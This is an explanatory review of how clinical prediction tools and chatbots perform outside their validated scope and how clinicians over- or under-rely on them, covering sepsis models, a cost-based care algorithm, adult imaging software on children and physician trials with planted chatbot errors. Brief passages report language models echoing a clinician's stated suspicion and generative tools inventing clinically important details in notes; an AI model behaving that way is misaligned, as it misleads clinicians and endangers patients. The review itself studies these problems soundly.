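Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals can retrain on their own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, evaluated it on 227,091 encounters at four American health systems that had each retrained it. To compare the sites, they set each site's cut-off so that the model identified 60 percent of septic patients.

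| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Cut-off score needed | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Septic patients left out of the analysis | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The new version outperformed the old one at every site. The old version, tested on the same patients, had an AUROC that ranged from 0.65 at the worst site to 0.84 at the best.

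The cut-offs show why a hospital can't simply copy another's settings. If Michigan had used Emory's cut-off of 37 instead of its own 14, the model would have found fewer than 60 percent of the septic patients there. The last row stems from Epic's advice that hospitals disregard scores from the first hour until a blood count is available. The researchers therefore excluded people who became septic within that hour and had no blood count. These patients made up 30 percent of all septic patients at Michigan, and the model offers no reliable warning for them.

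The results also depend on how researchers define sepsis. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran the new version at Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts hospital group, without showing clinicians the scores. Over 198,494 encounters, the AUROC was 0.94, 0.89 or 0.85, depending on which of three standard definitions they used.

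Those averages include many easy cases. About 68 percent of the encounters were emergency visits that ended with the patient going home, and hardly any of those patients had sepsis. Under the sepsis definition the hospital had used to train the model, the AUROC was 0.89 overall but only 0.75 among people admitted through the emergency department. A ward doctor who reads the 0.89 figure will expect the model to perform better on her patients than it does.

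In the preprint *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) found a larger gap. They used 31,951 stays at three hospitals near Boston to test a version of the model that had not been retrained locally. They first used the usual method, which takes one score per stay. For patients who became septic, this was the highest score in the eight hours before onset, and for everyone else it was the highest score in the whole stay. This method gave an AUROC of 0.86 and six false alerts for each true one.

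A clinician has to respond to an alert when it appears, without knowing whether or when sepsis will follow. Tuttle and colleagues therefore also checked, hour by hour, whether a patient's recent scores predicted sepsis in the next eight hours. The average AUROC was 0.62, with 24 false alerts for each true one. When they simulated muting further alerts for eight hours after each alert, as many hospitals do, the AUROC fell to 0.53, barely better than chance. They think an early false alert often muted a later correct one.

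Wong, Currey and colleagues nevertheless recommend muting to reduce the burden on staff, although they caution that it cannot make alerts more accurate. The two teams' figures are not directly comparable, because one studied retrained models and the other did not. Still, a hospital that tests the model without muting and then turns muting on is no longer using it as tested.

According to Epic, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version by August 2025. More than 100 organisations were still using the old version, four years after the Michigan study.

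### A prediction of cost read as a measure of need

Many American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra nurses, appointments and help coordinating their care. Places are limited, so they use software to choose who gets them. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) studied one widely sold algorithm at a large academic hospital, using records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients.

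The algorithm predicted the cost of each patient's care in the following year about equally well for both groups. The hospital used this predicted cost as a measure of how much each patient needed help. It automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of scores for the programme and referred those above the 55th to their primary care doctors for consideration.

Cost and need differ because a sick person who has trouble getting care does not cost much. Black patients cost about $1,800 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. The algorithm did not use race as an input, but it learned the lower spending from the other data. At the 97th percentile of its score, Black patients were sicker than white patients, with an average of 4.8 chronic conditions compared with 3.8.

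The researchers then simulated a selection that replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it. The Black share of those selected rose from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

The algorithm's errors in this study fell on Black patients as a group, mainly because it was designed to predict cost. Hanhart and Zohar cite the study as an example of errors that fall on groups underrepresented in the training data, but adding more Black patients to the data would still have led the algorithm to predict lower costs for them. When the researchers worked with the manufacturer on a version that combined predicted cost with predicted health, the measured bias fell by 84 percent.

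The hospital could have found the problem by using its own records to compare the chronic conditions of Black and white patients with equal scores. An ordinary accuracy check would have missed the problem because the score predicted cost accurately. Someone first had to ask whether cost was the right thing to predict for the programme's purpose.

### Adult imaging tools used on children

Clinicians can see a patient's age much more easily than the label an algorithm was trained on. The FDA and other regulators have cleared few imaging tools for children, and few product labels state whether a tool is suitable for them, so paediatric departments have a reason to try adult software. Users might treat an older child's chest as a small adult chest, which is nearly accurate for some tasks but badly wrong for others.

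Laborie, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of adult-trained artificial intelligence models in paediatric imaging*, reviewed 20 studies in which researchers ran adult tools on children's images without adapting them. All but two of the studies reported worse performance in children. The table gives some of the results. The Dice score measures how well the software's outline of an organ overlaps with an expert's, from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (a perfect match).

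| Task | Adults | Children |
|---|---|---|
| Finding lung nodules on CT, deep-learning tool (sensitivity) | 95.5% | 53.1% |
| Finding lung nodules on CT, older type of tool (sensitivity) | 83.9% | 68.4% |
| Outlining the lungs on X-rays (Dice) | 0.95 | 0.37 under age 2; 0.83 at 2–10; 0.94 at 11–17 |
| Outlining abdominal organs on CT (Dice) | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| Recognising pneumonia on X-rays (AUROC) | 0.95 | 0.82 |
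| Judging thyroid nodules, Duke University tool (specificity) | 52% | 36% |
| Judging thyroid nodules, AI-Thyroid (AUROC) | 0.92–0.94 | 0.91–0.93 |

Performance fell most for tools that search for something small. The deep-learning nodule finder was the better of the two tools in adults but the worse in children, so a hospital could not have used the adult results to choose the safer tool for children. Part of the reason is that the children's nodules were smaller, averaging 5.4 millimetres across compared with 11 in the adults. A commercial nodule finder from Siemens detected only 39 percent of nodules in 12- to 18-year-olds on thin-slice scans, but 68 percent once the researchers excluded nodules too small for the software's specification.

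Performance fell most for children under two in every type of task. Infants have triangular lungs, a high diaphragm and a heart that looks large for the chest. Healthy, growing children can also have slightly wedge-shaped vertebrae, which software built for adults may classify as mild fractures.

Radiotherapy software that outlines organs in the head and neck was one of the two exceptions. It worked as well in children as in adults when patients lay face up in a standard position. When they lay face down or turned, some of its outlines hardly overlapped with the expert's, in both adults and children. A user who worried only about age would have missed the effect of position.

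The table probably overstates how much of the loss comes from age. Many of the studies took their adult figures from earlier papers or the vendor, based on different patients and scanners. Most imaging tools also do somewhat worse at any new hospital, as Laborie and colleagues point out. The age gradient is better evidence, because several studies found it within a single set of children.

### A tool that mostly kept its accuracy

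Lunit INSIGHT CXR is a commercial tool that marks ten kinds of abnormality on chest X-rays. Its makers trained it on 262,445 X-rays of adults, and its European certificate covers patients aged 14 and over. In *Deep learning for pediatric chest x-ray diagnosis*, Agarwal, Rau and colleagues (2025) ran it on X-rays of 958 children aged 2 to 14 at a hospital in Freiburg, Germany. The AUROC was 0.94, and with the adult cut-off the tool flagged 175 of the 200 children who had a relevant abnormality.

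The tool also flagged 134 of the 758 children who had no relevant findings. Its AUROC was 0.91 at ages 2 to 6 and 0.96 at ages 7 to 14, and most of this difference came from false alarms. Sensitivity was similar in the two groups, at 88 and 86 percent, but specificity was 74 percent in the younger children and 90 percent in the older ones. The researchers suspect the thymus, a gland that is large in small children and can make the heart look enlarged.

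A higher cut-off removed many of the false alarms. The tool scores each finding from 0 to 100, and the adult cut-off is 15. Raising it to 44.5 increased specificity across all the children from 82 to 92 percent but lowered sensitivity from 87.5 to 80 percent, which means about 76 fewer false alarms and 15 more missed children in this group. The researchers chose the new cut-off using the same children they tested it on, so it needs testing in another group.

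The tool could also detect an abnormality but mislabel it. It marked a bone cancer in a 10-year-old's rib as consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material), fibrosis and a nodule, because bone cancer is not one of its ten findings. The mark would have helped a radiologist who examined that spot, but a doctor who accepted the label might have treated the child for a lung infection.

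These results do not extend to babies, because the study left out children under two. Shin, Son and colleagues (2022) included them when they tested the same product on 2,273 X-rays in *Diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence approved for adults*. Sensitivity was 67 percent and accuracy 87.5 percent. Accuracy rose to 96.9 percent when they excluded children aged two or under and ignored enlarged hearts. That figure may be too high because, according to Agarwal, Rau and colleagues, the radiologist who set the correct answers had seen the tool's output. The Freiburg study avoided this problem, though at least one of its authors is affiliated with Lunit. According to the paper, the company gave technical support but had no part in the design or analysis.

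Nine-year-olds were outside this tool's scope before the Freiburg study, but it appears to have worked well for them. A doctor who used it on a nine-year-old in 2020 would have had little basis for expecting that, and the same reasoning would have misled her about a one-year-old.

### Chatbots without clearance

Clinicians who use a chatbot often have no relevant test of it to extrapolate from. Weatherhead and colleagues note that large language models have done well on benchmarks of medical knowledge, and that clinicians use them informally for diagnostic guidance, decision support and paperwork. Hospitals call the unsanctioned use "shadow AI". Benchmark questions are fixed and have known answers, but in practice the clinician chooses which details about the patient to give the chatbot.

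It is hard to say how many doctors have asked an unapproved chatbot how to treat a patient. The AMA's figure for physicians using AI in 2026, 72 percent, also includes approved tools and office work. A survey of hospital doctors at one institution found that 66.7 percent used AI, but that figure does not measure this use separately either.

Oversight appears to be weak. In a 2025 survey by the publisher Elsevier of 2,206 clinicians in 109 countries, only 29 percent thought their institution governed AI well.

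Weatherhead and colleagues tested a belief held by many clinicians, that leaving out the name, record number and other direct identifiers keeps a patient anonymous. Each message in a chat may comply with American privacy rules, which list 18 kinds of identifier to remove before disclosing a record, but the messages together can still identify the patient. For example, if separate messages mention that a man is in his sixties, is widowed, has a rare infection and takes an unusual antibiotic, he may be the only person who fits the description.

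The researchers took 5,000 patients from a synthetic database of 133,262 and revealed up to 11 facts about each, one at a time, in the order a doctor might present a case. After each fact, they counted how many people in the database still matched. The count fell below five for 80 percent of the patients, typically at the seventh fact, and it fell to one for 65 percent.

To name those patients, an attacker would also need the transcript and a database of real people to compare it with. The counts would be higher in a larger population. But the simulation shows that a rule clinicians apply to each message separately protects patients less over a whole conversation.

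These surveys and the simulation don't measure whether the medical advice is good for the patient. Hanhart and Zohar warn that generative tools can omit or invent clinically important details in medical notes. A clinician can at least find out that no regulator has cleared the chatbot for her purpose and ask whether her hospital has tested it on that task.

### Lower accuracy and harm to patients

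In all four cases people treated a test of one thing as evidence about something close to it. They took results on recognised sepsis as evidence about unnoticed sepsis, cost as evidence of need, results in adults as evidence about children, and results on examination questions as evidence about patients. The cases differ in who could have noticed the mismatch. A radiologist knows that her patient is three years old. But a nurse who receives a sepsis alert can't see that Epic dated sepsis from the doctor's first order, and a doctor whose patient gets a low score for a care programme can't see that the score is based on cost. Only someone with access to the model's documentation and to many patients' records could have found the problems with the sepsis and care programme scores.

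There is much less evidence of harm than of error. The Michigan researchers counted septic patients for whom the model raised no alert, but did not show that any of them died or were treated later because of the missing alert. Doctors could still recognise sepsis without one. A missing alert does harm if staff take it as reassurance, and false alerts do harm if they take time from other patients or teach staff to ignore true alerts. The study did not measure either effect.

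The paediatric studies reviewed by Laborie and colleagues all used stored images, so the software's errors did not affect any child's treatment. The studies show what would probably happen if clinicians relied on these tools, but not how many clinicians do. In 2022 the American College of Radiology warned that adult triage software could push children's urgent scans down the queue. Laborie and colleagues searched for original studies of such software in children but found none.

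The cost algorithm comes closest to demonstrated harm, because the hospital was using its scores to offer places in a programme, and sicker Black patients lost places to healthier white patients. The researchers measured who was selected and how ill they were, but did not follow the patients who were passed over to see whether their health suffered.

To show that a tool harms or helps patients, researchers would have to compare outcomes for similar patients with and without it. This gets harder once the tool is in routine use. Wong, Currey and colleagues would have liked to run both versions of the sepsis model silently and compare them, but the four health systems already depended on the alerts for patient care.

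## Why clinicians accept predictions they should question

Hospitals count on clinicians to catch a tool's mistakes using what they know about the patient, such as a child's age. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) cautions that people don't always review AI output effectively or consistently. Some of the reasons are psychological, but clinicians also have trouble learning when to reject the output because accepting it is usually right.

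### Over-reliance, under-reliance and reasonable deference

A clinician over-relies on a tool when she acts on output that doesn't deserve it, and under-relies when she ignores output that does.

One cause of over-reliance is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of seeking and weighing evidence oneself. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, reports that researchers first described this bias in aviation and later in clinical decision support. A doctor may treat an infection because the software marked one, or a nurse may skip a check because no alert appeared. Even without automation bias, a doctor who weighs all the evidence carefully may trust a tool too much because its published accuracy figures are misleading.

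Deferring to a tool is often reasonable. Doctors routinely act on laboratory results and radiology reports that they can't check. If the resident with the 58-year-old patient accepts the negative result from IDx-DR, she may be wrong about one time in 29, and she might do no better by studying the photograph herself. If this patient does have retinopathy, the tool made an error, but relying on it may still have been sensible. Generally, deferring is reasonable when the tool is likely to be more accurate than the clinician on this kind of case and she has no specific sign that this patient is an exception.

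Experiments tend to blur this distinction, because researchers usually measure over-reliance by how often participants accept advice that the researchers know to be wrong. Someone who always follows a very accurate tool will accept all its errors, yet she might make more errors without it. To judge reliance, researchers also need to know how often participants reject good advice.

### What always deferring gains and costs

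Deferring to a tool can look good on average and still harm some patients. In a hypothetical example, a clinician and a tool each answer a yes-or-no question about 1,000 patients, 100 of whom fall outside the tool's validated scope. The clinician is right in 80 percent of cases, both inside and outside that scope. The tool is right in 92 percent of cases inside it and 55 percent outside it.

| Policy | Correct among 900 patients in scope | Correct among 100 patients outside scope | Correct overall |
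|---|---|---|---|
| Never use the tool | 720 | 80 | 80.0% |
| Always defer to the tool | 828 | 55 | 88.3% |
| Defer only within scope | 828 | 80 | 90.8% |

A hospital that compared its accuracy before and after buying the tool would see an improvement of 8.3 percentage points, even though accuracy for patients outside the tool's scope would have fallen by 25 points. The 108 extra correct answers among the other patients outnumber the 25 lost among those outside the scope.

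The problem is hard to see in average accuracy, even when many patients are outside the tool's scope. A clinician who always defers to the tool is right in 92 − 37s percent of cases, where s is the fraction of patients outside the scope. That stays above 80 percent until s reaches 12/37, about a third of patients.

Deferring only within scope gives the best result, but it requires the clinician to sort the patients perfectly. Suppose instead that she uses her own judgement whenever she suspects that a patient is outside the scope. She correctly suspects a fraction d of the patients who are outside and wrongly suspects a fraction f of those who are inside. Compared with always deferring, her accuracy changes by

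2.5d − 10.8f percentage points,

because a correct suspicion gains 25 points on a tenth of the patients and a mistaken one loses 12 points on nine tenths of them. If she catches half of the out-of-scope patients but also doubts one ordinary patient in five, her overall accuracy falls by 0.9 points. The out-of-scope patients would be better off and the others worse off. To come out ahead overall, she has to be more than four times as likely to suspect an out-of-scope patient as an ordinary one. A general attitude of scepticism won't achieve that.

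The 25-point loss holds only if the clinician is as accurate with out-of-scope patients as with others. A paediatrician may well be as accurate with a child whom the tool's developers would have excluded. But she might be right only half the time about a rare disease that is difficult for everyone, and she would then do better to defer to the tool even though the patient is outside its scope.

### Confidence from ordinary cases

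In the example, 72 of the tool's 117 errors concern patients within its scope. Even a clinician who learned of every error would mostly see the tool fail on ordinary patients. She would have to keep separate counts for ordinary and unusual patients to discover that the error rate is far higher for the unusual ones.

A clinician might come to trust a tool for every patient. At first she checks its answers and finds most of them correct. Checking takes time and seldom changes her decision, so she does it less. When an unusual patient arrives, the answer appears in the usual format, and she treats it like any other. She may not be able to tell from the tool's stated certainty that something is wrong. Health Education England, which trained staff for the National Health Service, notes that a tool can give a wrong answer with high certainty, especially when a patient differs greatly from those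 in its training data. One of its examples is software reading a chest X-ray of someone who has had part of a lung removed, when it has never been trained on such an image.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, by Dratsch and colleagues, describes an experiment that followed a similar sequence. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists saw suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

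| Readers | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These differences are very large, but they combine the help from a right suggestion with the harm from a wrong one. Every radiologist saw the ten correct suggestions first, so the experiment can't show how much that early success contributed.

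Frequent errors can destroy clinicians' confidence in a tool. *The importance of clinical experience in AI-assisted corneal diagnosis* reports that two of its researchers came to distrust the AI altogether after trying a set of outputs of which half were wrong, so the study itself used a set with 30 percent wrong. A tool that is wrong 12 percent of the time, as in the invented example, gives its users less reason to distrust it.

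Medical data often contain far more examples of one category than another, such as many healthy people and few sick ones. This imbalance can also distort reliance on AI. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025), which used fictitious scenarios, it made participants rely on the AI less appropriately. The imbalance also combined with their tendency to neglect how common a condition is, and it affected their decisions even before they saw the AI's advice.

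### Agreement that feels like confirmation

Clinicians who can't test a tool often compare its output with what they already think. Interviews about CONCERN, a tool that predicts whether a hospital patient will deteriorate, illustrate this. The tool shows a green, yellow or red circle beside the patient's name. Schwartz, George and colleagues (2022), in *Factors Influencing Clinician Trust in Predictive Clinical Decision Support Systems*, interviewed eight nurses, eight physicians and a physician assistant who had used it for one to six months at two Mass General Brigham hospitals.

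The clinicians trusted CONCERN more when the circle matched their own impression of the patient and less when it didn't. Nobody asked for a measure of its accuracy, though some said when prompted that one would help. A clinician who judges a tool this way trusts it less in the cases where it might be correcting her. If both are wrong about a patient, their agreement makes her more confident in the wrong judgment.

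Agreement between a clinician and a tool is weaker evidence when they tend to make the same mistakes. With the invented accuracies, and within the tool's scope, both are right in 73.6 percent of cases and both are wrong in 1.6 percent if their errors are unrelated, so when they agree, they are right 98 percent of the time. But if the tool errs only on patients whom the clinician also gets wrong, both are wrong in 8 percent of cases, and their agreement is right only 91 percent of the time. Outside the scope, even with unrelated errors, agreement is right 83 percent of the time, barely better than the clinician's own 80 percent. A clinician who doesn't notice that she has left the scope will still treat agreement as 98 percent reliable.

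Radiologists seem to make the mistake of treating AI predictions as statistically independent of their own information. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports this finding from an experiment that gave AI predictions to professional radiologists.

The overlap is unusually clear in CONCERN, which uses how often nurses record vital signs and write notes, as well as what they write. Worried nurses document differently, so a red circle may partly reflect the nurse's own worry. One nurse said she could use a red score as evidence that a patient needed intervention. A doctor who hears about both the nurse's concern and the red circle may then count them as separate evidence, even though they overlap. Some nurses also said they had changed, or would change, their documentation to make the score better match their impression.

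A similar thing can happen with language models. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) compared models' answers before and after they received an expert clinician's reasoning. The models' lists of diagnoses and next steps overlapped more with the clinician's after they received it. If a doctor tells a model what she suspects and it repeats her suspicion, she hasn't obtained an independent second opinion.

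Schwartz and colleagues saw no tendency among their interviewees to over-rely on CONCERN. Many described it as one piece of information among several, and some thought about its scope without being asked. One physician said it would be valid only in intensive care if all its training data had come from there. A nurse pointed out that a fast heart rate can be normal after a heart transplant. But interviews can't show what clinicians do on a busy ward, and the participants knew that the interviewer belonged to the CONCERN team. Several clinicians also expected to rely on such tools more at night, when they cover more patients and know them less well. They would then be less likely to notice that a patient was an exception.

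### Clearance, adoption and colleagues' stories

A doctor may also assume that a tool is good enough for her patient because the regulator cleared it and her hospital bought it. But the evidence behind the clearance may include few patients like hers, and the hospital may not have tested the tool on its own records before buying it. Wide adoption doesn't prove that a tool works well either. The Epic Sepsis Model, for example, was widely adopted but predicted sepsis poorly.

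Little direct evidence shows that clinicians make this inference, though some findings suggest they do. Interviewees in the CONCERN study said that published, peer-reviewed research would increase their trust. They also gave weight to colleagues' stories, such as one about a patient whose deterioration the tool had caught early. A published study usually reports an average. The stories are a selected sample, since a colleague is more likely to hear about a dramatic rescue than about a patient the tool missed.

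General practitioners interviewed for *User and Developer Views on Using AI Technologies*, a study of tools for detecting skin cancer, assumed that regular updates would keep improving the software as it learned from new data. The cleared diagnostic tools now in use don't learn this way, so a doctor who believes they do may wrongly expect last year's errors to be fixed.

A tool can also go unchecked because the doctor assumes that the hospital monitors it, while the hospital assumes that the vendor does or that doctors will complain. *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* calls this a “responsibility vacuum”. One interviewee described a model that had performed very well on one group of patients and then failed on different subgroups.

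### Slow or missing feedback

If IDx-DR misses a case of retinopathy, the clinic may not find out until the patient's next screening a year later. By then someone else may be reading the result, and nobody can easily tell whether the disease was already there at the earlier screening. False positives can also go unnoticed. If a tool wrongly flags an infection, and the patient is treated and recovers, the recovery looks like proof that the tool was right.

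Hospitals don't reliably monitor prediction tools for errors. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* describes the monitoring of radiology tools as mostly manual and reactive, based on informal comments, occasional audits and incident reports. Audits often require someone to establish the correct answer for each case. Incident reports don't help much because hospitals report few adverse events involving medical devices, as *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* notes. It adds that if radiologists stop reading the X-rays that software calls normal, a hospital can no longer find errors by comparing their readings with the software's.

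Even quick feedback may not be enough for clinicians to notice that a prediction is wrong. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, had physicians treat a series of fictitious patients whom an AI system had labelled as either highly or barely sensitive to a medicine. The labels were wrong, because all the patients were equally sensitive. The physicians saw the outcome of each treatment, which gave them enough information to discover the error, but they struggled to do so. Doctors on a real ward see fewer outcomes, see them later, and have to separate the treatment's effects from those of everything else they did.

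A clinician's own sense of how well she is doing is a poor guide to whether a tool is helping her. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (Hayden, Blanco and colleagues, 2026), 185 second-year medical students ranked possible diagnoses before and after using a chatbot. Accuracy rose for 65 students and fell for 26. Both groups rated the chatbot as more influential than did the students whose accuracy stayed the same, so they had noticed that it changed their minds, but apparently not whether the change was for the better. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians were right in 62.5 percent of cases when a support tool suggested the correct diagnosis and 40 percent when it didn't. They felt somewhat more confident with the tool, though the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and their confidence didn't vary with whether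 the tool was right.

### A randomised trial with planted errors

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) tested whether physicians trained in AI would catch a chatbot's mistakes. The researchers recruited 44 physicians from several institutions in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers.

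Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six short written cases, in person or by video link. They could use ordinary diagnostic resources and recommendations from GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The researchers randomly assigned 22 physicians to a control group, which got the model's unmodified recommendations. The other 22 got recommendations with deliberate errors in three cases. According to the trial's public record, *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, the errors were subtle but clinically significant, and trained doctors should have been able to identify them.

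Three physicians scored the answers without knowing which group each participant was in. Under the scoring rules in the registration, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), participants earned points in each case for listing three possible diagnoses, giving findings for and against each, choosing the most likely one and proposing up to three next steps.

| | Control group | Group with planted errors | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
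|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Accuracy of the top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

The adjusted differences come from a statistical model and are somewhat larger than the raw ones. If the scores cover all six vignettes, as the registered plan implies, and the errors lowered scores only in the three vignettes that had them, the loss in those three was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research, reports that about 70 percent of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT. The average therefore presumably includes some physicians who never saw the errors.

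The trial gives good evidence that flawed advice led to worse answers than sound advice, even among physicians who had learned how to evaluate it. It can't show whether the training helped, since every participant had received it. The size of the effect in practice is also uncertain, because the trial had 44 participants in one country and used six written cases. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), a later study by the same group, tested prompts meant to reduce the effect.

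### Whether the machine matters

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object to reading this result as automation bias. They argue that wrong information misleads people whatever its source. A physician who got the same false recommendation from a senior colleague or a textbook might also have done worse. And a physician who got it from the machine might have searched the evidence thoroughly and still found the error persuasive, in which case she didn't accept the machine's answer in place of her own search.

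The objection is valid for this trial. Both groups had GPT-4o, and neither got the planted errors from a human. The trial also had no group without advice, so the 14-point difference combines the harm from errors with the loss of the help correct advice would have given.

Qazi's trial had no comparison group that worked without AI advice. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) used a similar scoring system, and its American physicians scored a median of 74 percent with conventional resources alone, almost exactly what Qazi's participants scored with the flawed advice. But the cases and the physicians were different, so the match may well be a coincidence.

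A trial that could separate the explanations would give physicians identical text under different labels. Some would get correct advice and others wrong advice, attributed either to an AI system or to an experienced colleague, and a fifth group would get none. The effect specific to the machine would then be

(score with correct AI advice − score with wrong AI advice) − (score with correct colleague's advice − score with wrong colleague's advice).

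If wrong advice lowered performance by 14 points under both labels, the label would have no effect, and Zwaan and colleagues would be right. If the drop was 14 points under the AI label and 5 under the colleague label, 9 points would be due to the label. Comparison with the group without advice would show how much wrong advice lowers physicians' performance. Researchers should also record what else participants looked up, because automation bias is a claim about how people search as well as what they answer.

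Gaube and colleagues (2021) gave physicians chest X-rays with accurate or inaccurate advice, which they attributed to either an AI system or a radiologist. According to *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (2026), physicians at different levels of expertise were susceptible to incorrect advice, but the experiment doesn't establish an effect specific to AI in every setting. A later experiment, *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, used the same two labels. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals in which incorrect AI recommendations reduced accuracy significantly below the baseline without advice. So incorrect advice can be worse than no advice, whether or not attributing it to AI increases the harm.

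The cause of the error matters for choosing a remedy, even though it makes no difference to the patient. If people are especially inclined to believe machines, teaching them about machines might help. If instead they are misled by any plausible text, they need better checking habits, and a chatbot is dangerous mainly because it produces so much of that text.

### Expertise

The mammogram experiment suggests that experience gives some protection. Health Education England's report describes specialists as more sceptical of AI in their own field than generalists and junior colleagues are. It also cites research showing that clinicians are more likely to trust AI on matters outside their expertise.

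In a recent experiment, nearly 800 participants, from laypeople to primary care physicians, used a dermatology tool that explained its reasoning in plain language. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, a university news item, reports that the influence of wrong explanations fell sharply with clinical training but didn't disappear. Across studies, however, the scoping review *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine* found that expertise had less consistent effects than the clinician's prior attitude to AI and the correctness of the advice.

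Clinicians may accept predictions they should question because knowing about a disease doesn't tell them how a tool works. An experienced radiologist can see that a supposed fracture is a healthy child's wedge-shaped vertebra, but experience with sepsis would not have told a doctor that Epic's model used her own antibiotic orders as an input. The clinicians with the strongest reason to use a tool outside its scope, such as a general radiologist with no paediatric colleague to call, are often the least able to catch its mistakes there.

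### Ignoring good advice

Clinicians also make the opposite error of giving predictions too little weight. The radiologists in Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues' experiment did this, and also treated the AI's predictions as independent of their own information. On average, the predictions didn't improve the radiologists' performance, but extra information about the patient did.

In a trial by Goh and colleagues, fifty physicians diagnosed up to six vignettes each. Those with access to GPT-4 scored a median of 76 percent, compared with 74 percent for those without, and the difference was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*. The physicians with access may have disregarded the model's good answers, or they may have asked it less useful questions than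 the researchers did.

*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* evaluated an assistant at 16 primary care clinics in Kenya. Clinicians ignored many of the assistant's beneficial recommendations. In a parallel study, they reported losing confidence in it when its responses didn't fit the situation, which happened in a minority of cases.

These clinicians judged the whole tool by its bad answers, much as others judge it by its good ones. In the invented example, a clinician who stops using the tool after a bad error on an unusual patient lowers her overall accuracy from 88.3 to 80 percent. If she had known what kind of patient the tool handles badly, she could have distrusted it only for those patients and kept most of the benefit.

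### Planted errors and out-of-scope cases

In Qazi and colleagues' trial, researchers planted wrong advice in cases that physicians should have been able to diagnose, and the only sign of trouble was in the advice itself. When a case is outside a tool's scope, the sign is in the patient, the scanner or the question being asked, and a clinician who notices it should check the output more carefully, even if the output turns out to be correct. A trial with planted errors therefore measures whether clinicians can spot a mistake, not whether they can recognize a case in which mistakes are more likely.

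To test whether clinicians recognize when a case is outside a tool's scope, researchers could give radiologists a real tool designed for adults' X-rays, have them use it on both adults' and children's X-rays, and see whether they accept its output less readily for the children. No such experiment on clinicians appears to have been published since 2025.

A few experiments outside medicine have examined how people use a model's predictions for cases unlike its training data. *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (2022) reports that Chiang and Yin found people relied on a model more for such cases, although it performed worse on them. This suggests that people may rely on a model most when a case is unfamiliar to them too. In *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations* (2021), people predicted reoffending and guessed professions. The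 paper concludes that a person and a model together have a better chance of beating either alone on such cases, because the model performs worse there. Neither experiment tested clinicians, who know more about their cases and have more at stake.

*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* may be the closest medical study. It gave language models real admission records of patients with rare blood diseases, then showed physicians the models' answers, including errors the models had made on their own. When an answer was biased, the physicians' second diagnosis was often no better than their first, or was worse, and seeing the model's reasoning didn't change this. The physicians tended to rate the biased answers as neutral or poor, so they probably noticed something wrong. An unchanged diagnosis may mean that they sensibly ignored the advice. The estimated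 effect is extremely imprecise, with a confidence interval for the odds ratio from about 6 to almost 5,900.

Evidence from real clinics is sparse, and not all of it is worrying. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial that checked for signs that physicians had copied the chatbot's assessments. A classifier could barely tell the notes of physicians who had the chatbot's help from those of physicians who didn't. This is evidence against wholesale copying, but it doesn't show what the physicians would have done with a wrong assessment.

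Many studies can't assess over-reliance. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, a study of software that detects collapsed lungs, acknowledges that it included only correct AI output and so can't assess automation bias. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 studies and found that 57 explicitly measured trust, 41 of them mainly by asking participants how much they trusted the tool.

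## Whether a prediction tool can be trusted or only relied on

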